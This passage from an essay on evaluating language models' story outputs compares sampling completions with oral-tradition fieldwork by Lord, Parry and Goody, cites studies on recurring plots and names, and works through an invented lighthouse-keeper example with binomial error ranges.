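Many records together can also reveal an order that none of them shows alone. Benzon's *In some ways, some contexts, LLMs may provide a useful model* (2026) suggests language models as a possible model of how people recall oral works, and quotes an experiment by the psychologist David Rubin. Fifty students recalled what they could of the 52-word preamble to the United States Constitution. Rubin used the whole group's results to rank the words from most to least often recalled. Given that ranking and the number of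 words a student had recalled, he could identify which words they were with 95% accuracy.

Comparing completions requires a definition of "the same" at each level of interest, such as wording, episode and plot. Lord's list of how songs change between singers, which Varshney quotes, could serve as a checklist. A singer may use more or fewer lines, add ornament, change the order, add or omit material, or replace one theme with another.

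How a song is recorded affects its text. Earlier evidence about oral technique came from songs that singers dictated and editors then tidied. In *Homer's Originality*, Lord reports that dictation and editing both made the songs more regular, and that singers reshape their formulas in performance much more actively than Parry first thought. An evaluator who reads only outputs that someone has shortened, corrected or regenerated will probably underestimate variation in the same way.

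For a model, the occasion includes the rest of the conversation. In *ChatGPT tells 20 versions of its prototypical story* (2023), Benzon sent ChatGPT the single word "story" ten times in one session and once in each of ten new sessions. He expected more variety within the single session, where the model could take its earlier stories into account. The protagonist was named Elara in two of the ten single-session stories and in five of the ten from separate sessions. This fits his expectation, but even if all twenty stories were independent draws, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time. Benzon calls the comparison quick and dirty.

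Publishing one version can make it the standard, as Goody found when educated LoDagaa took his book for the real Bagre. A widely shared screenshot can similarly make one output the standard by which people judge a model. A model's outputs can also influence later models, because developers train new models on the outputs of old ones. Varshney notes that many models reply "GPT-4" when asked who they are.

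### Sampling in layers

Goody's recordings were hard to interpret partly because the reciter, the setting and the recording method often changed together. An evaluator can avoid this by changing one thing at a time:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings. Write down what will count as the same wording, the same episode and the same plot.
2. Draw several completions, each in a new session, and keep all of them unedited. Count how many contain each feature.
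3. Do the same with other prompts. Some should reword the original request, and others should change its subject.
4. Send all the prompts to other models, with the same number of completions for each.

The evaluator should keep the counts for each prompt and model separate. A feature that recurs under only one prompt probably comes from that prompt, while one that recurs under many is more likely to be characteristic of the model. If other models share the feature, the cause may be similar training or the task itself. People's answers to the same prompts would help separate these two explanations.

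Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, show what the second layer can add. For each of 236 countries, they asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini 50 times for a 1,500-word "potential" story. In most of the American stories, someone returns to a small town and revives it by organising a community event. Someone who read only one of these would take it to be about a particular person in a particular place. After reading all 50, they would see that the plot is stable, but might well attribute it to the word "American".

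The stories for other countries make that explanation unlikely, because they have largely the same plot with different symbols. In many of the Norwegian stories, a village girl meets forest spirits who warn her of a threat, and she organises the community against it. In a story for Ghana, the protagonist revives a village with a festival of traditional dance.

Rettberg and Wigers conclude from 11,800 stories that the model has one basic plot, but they used word counts for an overview and did close reading only for selected countries. The country prompts differed only in the nationality, so the plot could come partly from the shared wording. The paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, covers only one model.

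Benzon's one-word prompt produced a different plot, in which a fairy-tale protagonist explores the world and brings something of value home. All ten stories from separate sessions followed it, although the model could still produce another kind of story up to 26% of the time. In both this plot and the small-town plot, a protagonist does something that benefits a community. Whether they count as one plot depends on how coarsely the evaluator describes them.

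Agreement between models calls for particular caution. If an evaluator picks three models at random and all three favour a plot, as few as 37% of models might favour it, by the same calculation as for the odd detail. Models that learned from one another's outputs also provide less evidence than independent models, as problems made from one template provide less evidence than independent problems.

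### Four invented completions

Suppose an evaluator sends one model the prompt "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper" four times, in separate sessions.

| Completion | Keeper | Trouble | What the keeper does | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elias | The lamp fails | Lights a fire to guide a fishing boat | The fishermen stay for supper |
| 2 | Mara | A storm | Rows out to a sinking boat | She takes in the boy she saved |
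| 3 | Jonas | A storm | Rings a bell until a ship turns away from the rocks | The captain visits every year |
| 4 | Elias | A letter from his brother | Rows ashore to see him | The brothers share the lighthouse |

Someone who read only the fourth story would expect the model to write about family quarrels, not rescues. After reading all four, the evaluator can see that rescues are common and that the wording, the names and the kind of trouble vary. But the rates remain very uncertain. A rescue in three of four stories is compatible with a rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and the name Elias in two of four with a rate from 7% to 93%.

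In all four stories, a lonely keeper ends up with company. This result is less secure than it looks, because the evaluator noticed the pattern only after reading the stories, and almost any four stories have something in common if described abstractly enough. If the evaluator had specified this plot beforehand, four out of four would suggest that the model produces it more than 47% of the time. Because the evaluator didn't, only new completions can test it.

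Combining the most common features into a typical story would also be a mistake. Elias is the most common keeper, a storm is the most common trouble and a rescue is the most common response, but Elias doesn't rescue anyone from a storm in any of the four stories. Goody objected to merged versions of myths for this reason. Lord mentions an assistant of Parry's who hoped to write down a song over several performances, filling in each time what he had missed before, but soon gave up because the performances differed so much.

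The next step is to ask for four stories about a baker and four about a bus driver. If Elias keeps appearing, the model probably produces the name across many prompts. If the rescues disappear, the lighthouse setting probably led to them. If lonely people keep finding company, the evaluator can send the same prompts to other models and to human writers for comparison. Four completions per prompt are enough to suggest such patterns, but measuring how common they are requires more.

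### Where the comparison fails

Reciters remember their earlier performances, so no fieldworker could return the headman of Biro to his state before his first recitation to see what else he might have said. Performing can also change how a performer remembers a piece. Rubin, in a passage Benzon quotes, writes that people may sing a favourite song hundreds of times, and that this much practice binds it into a single unit in memory.

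Sampling a fixed model doesn't change it, and one call doesn't affect another unless the software passes something between them. An evaluator can therefore draw independent completions and, with the right software, regenerate any of them from its seed. In his 2023 study, Benzon says that generating texts systematically in this way is difficult, if not impossible, when people write them.

A singer may shorten a tale when his listeners grow restless, and Farrell considers this relationship with an audience an essential difference between singers and models. A user's replies also influence what a model writes later in a conversation, but an evaluator can save the conversation and send it again to get another reply, which a fieldworker can't do with a live performance in a coffee house.

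Lord claimed that a song has no original, and likewise no completion is the original from which the others depart. But a model with a fixed prompt and settings has a definite output distribution. An evaluator with access to its token probabilities can often compute how likely a given text is, whereas Lord had no way to calculate how likely Avdo was to expand a scene.

The fieldwork can help an evaluator decide which features to record and what to vary, but it doesn't provide sample sizes or error rates for models. For example, the difference in length between the headman's two recitations doesn't show how much a model's completions vary in length. For those numbers, an evaluator has to rely on the binomial intervals and variance formulas described earlier. These methods assume that draws are independent, which isn't true of a reciter's performances.
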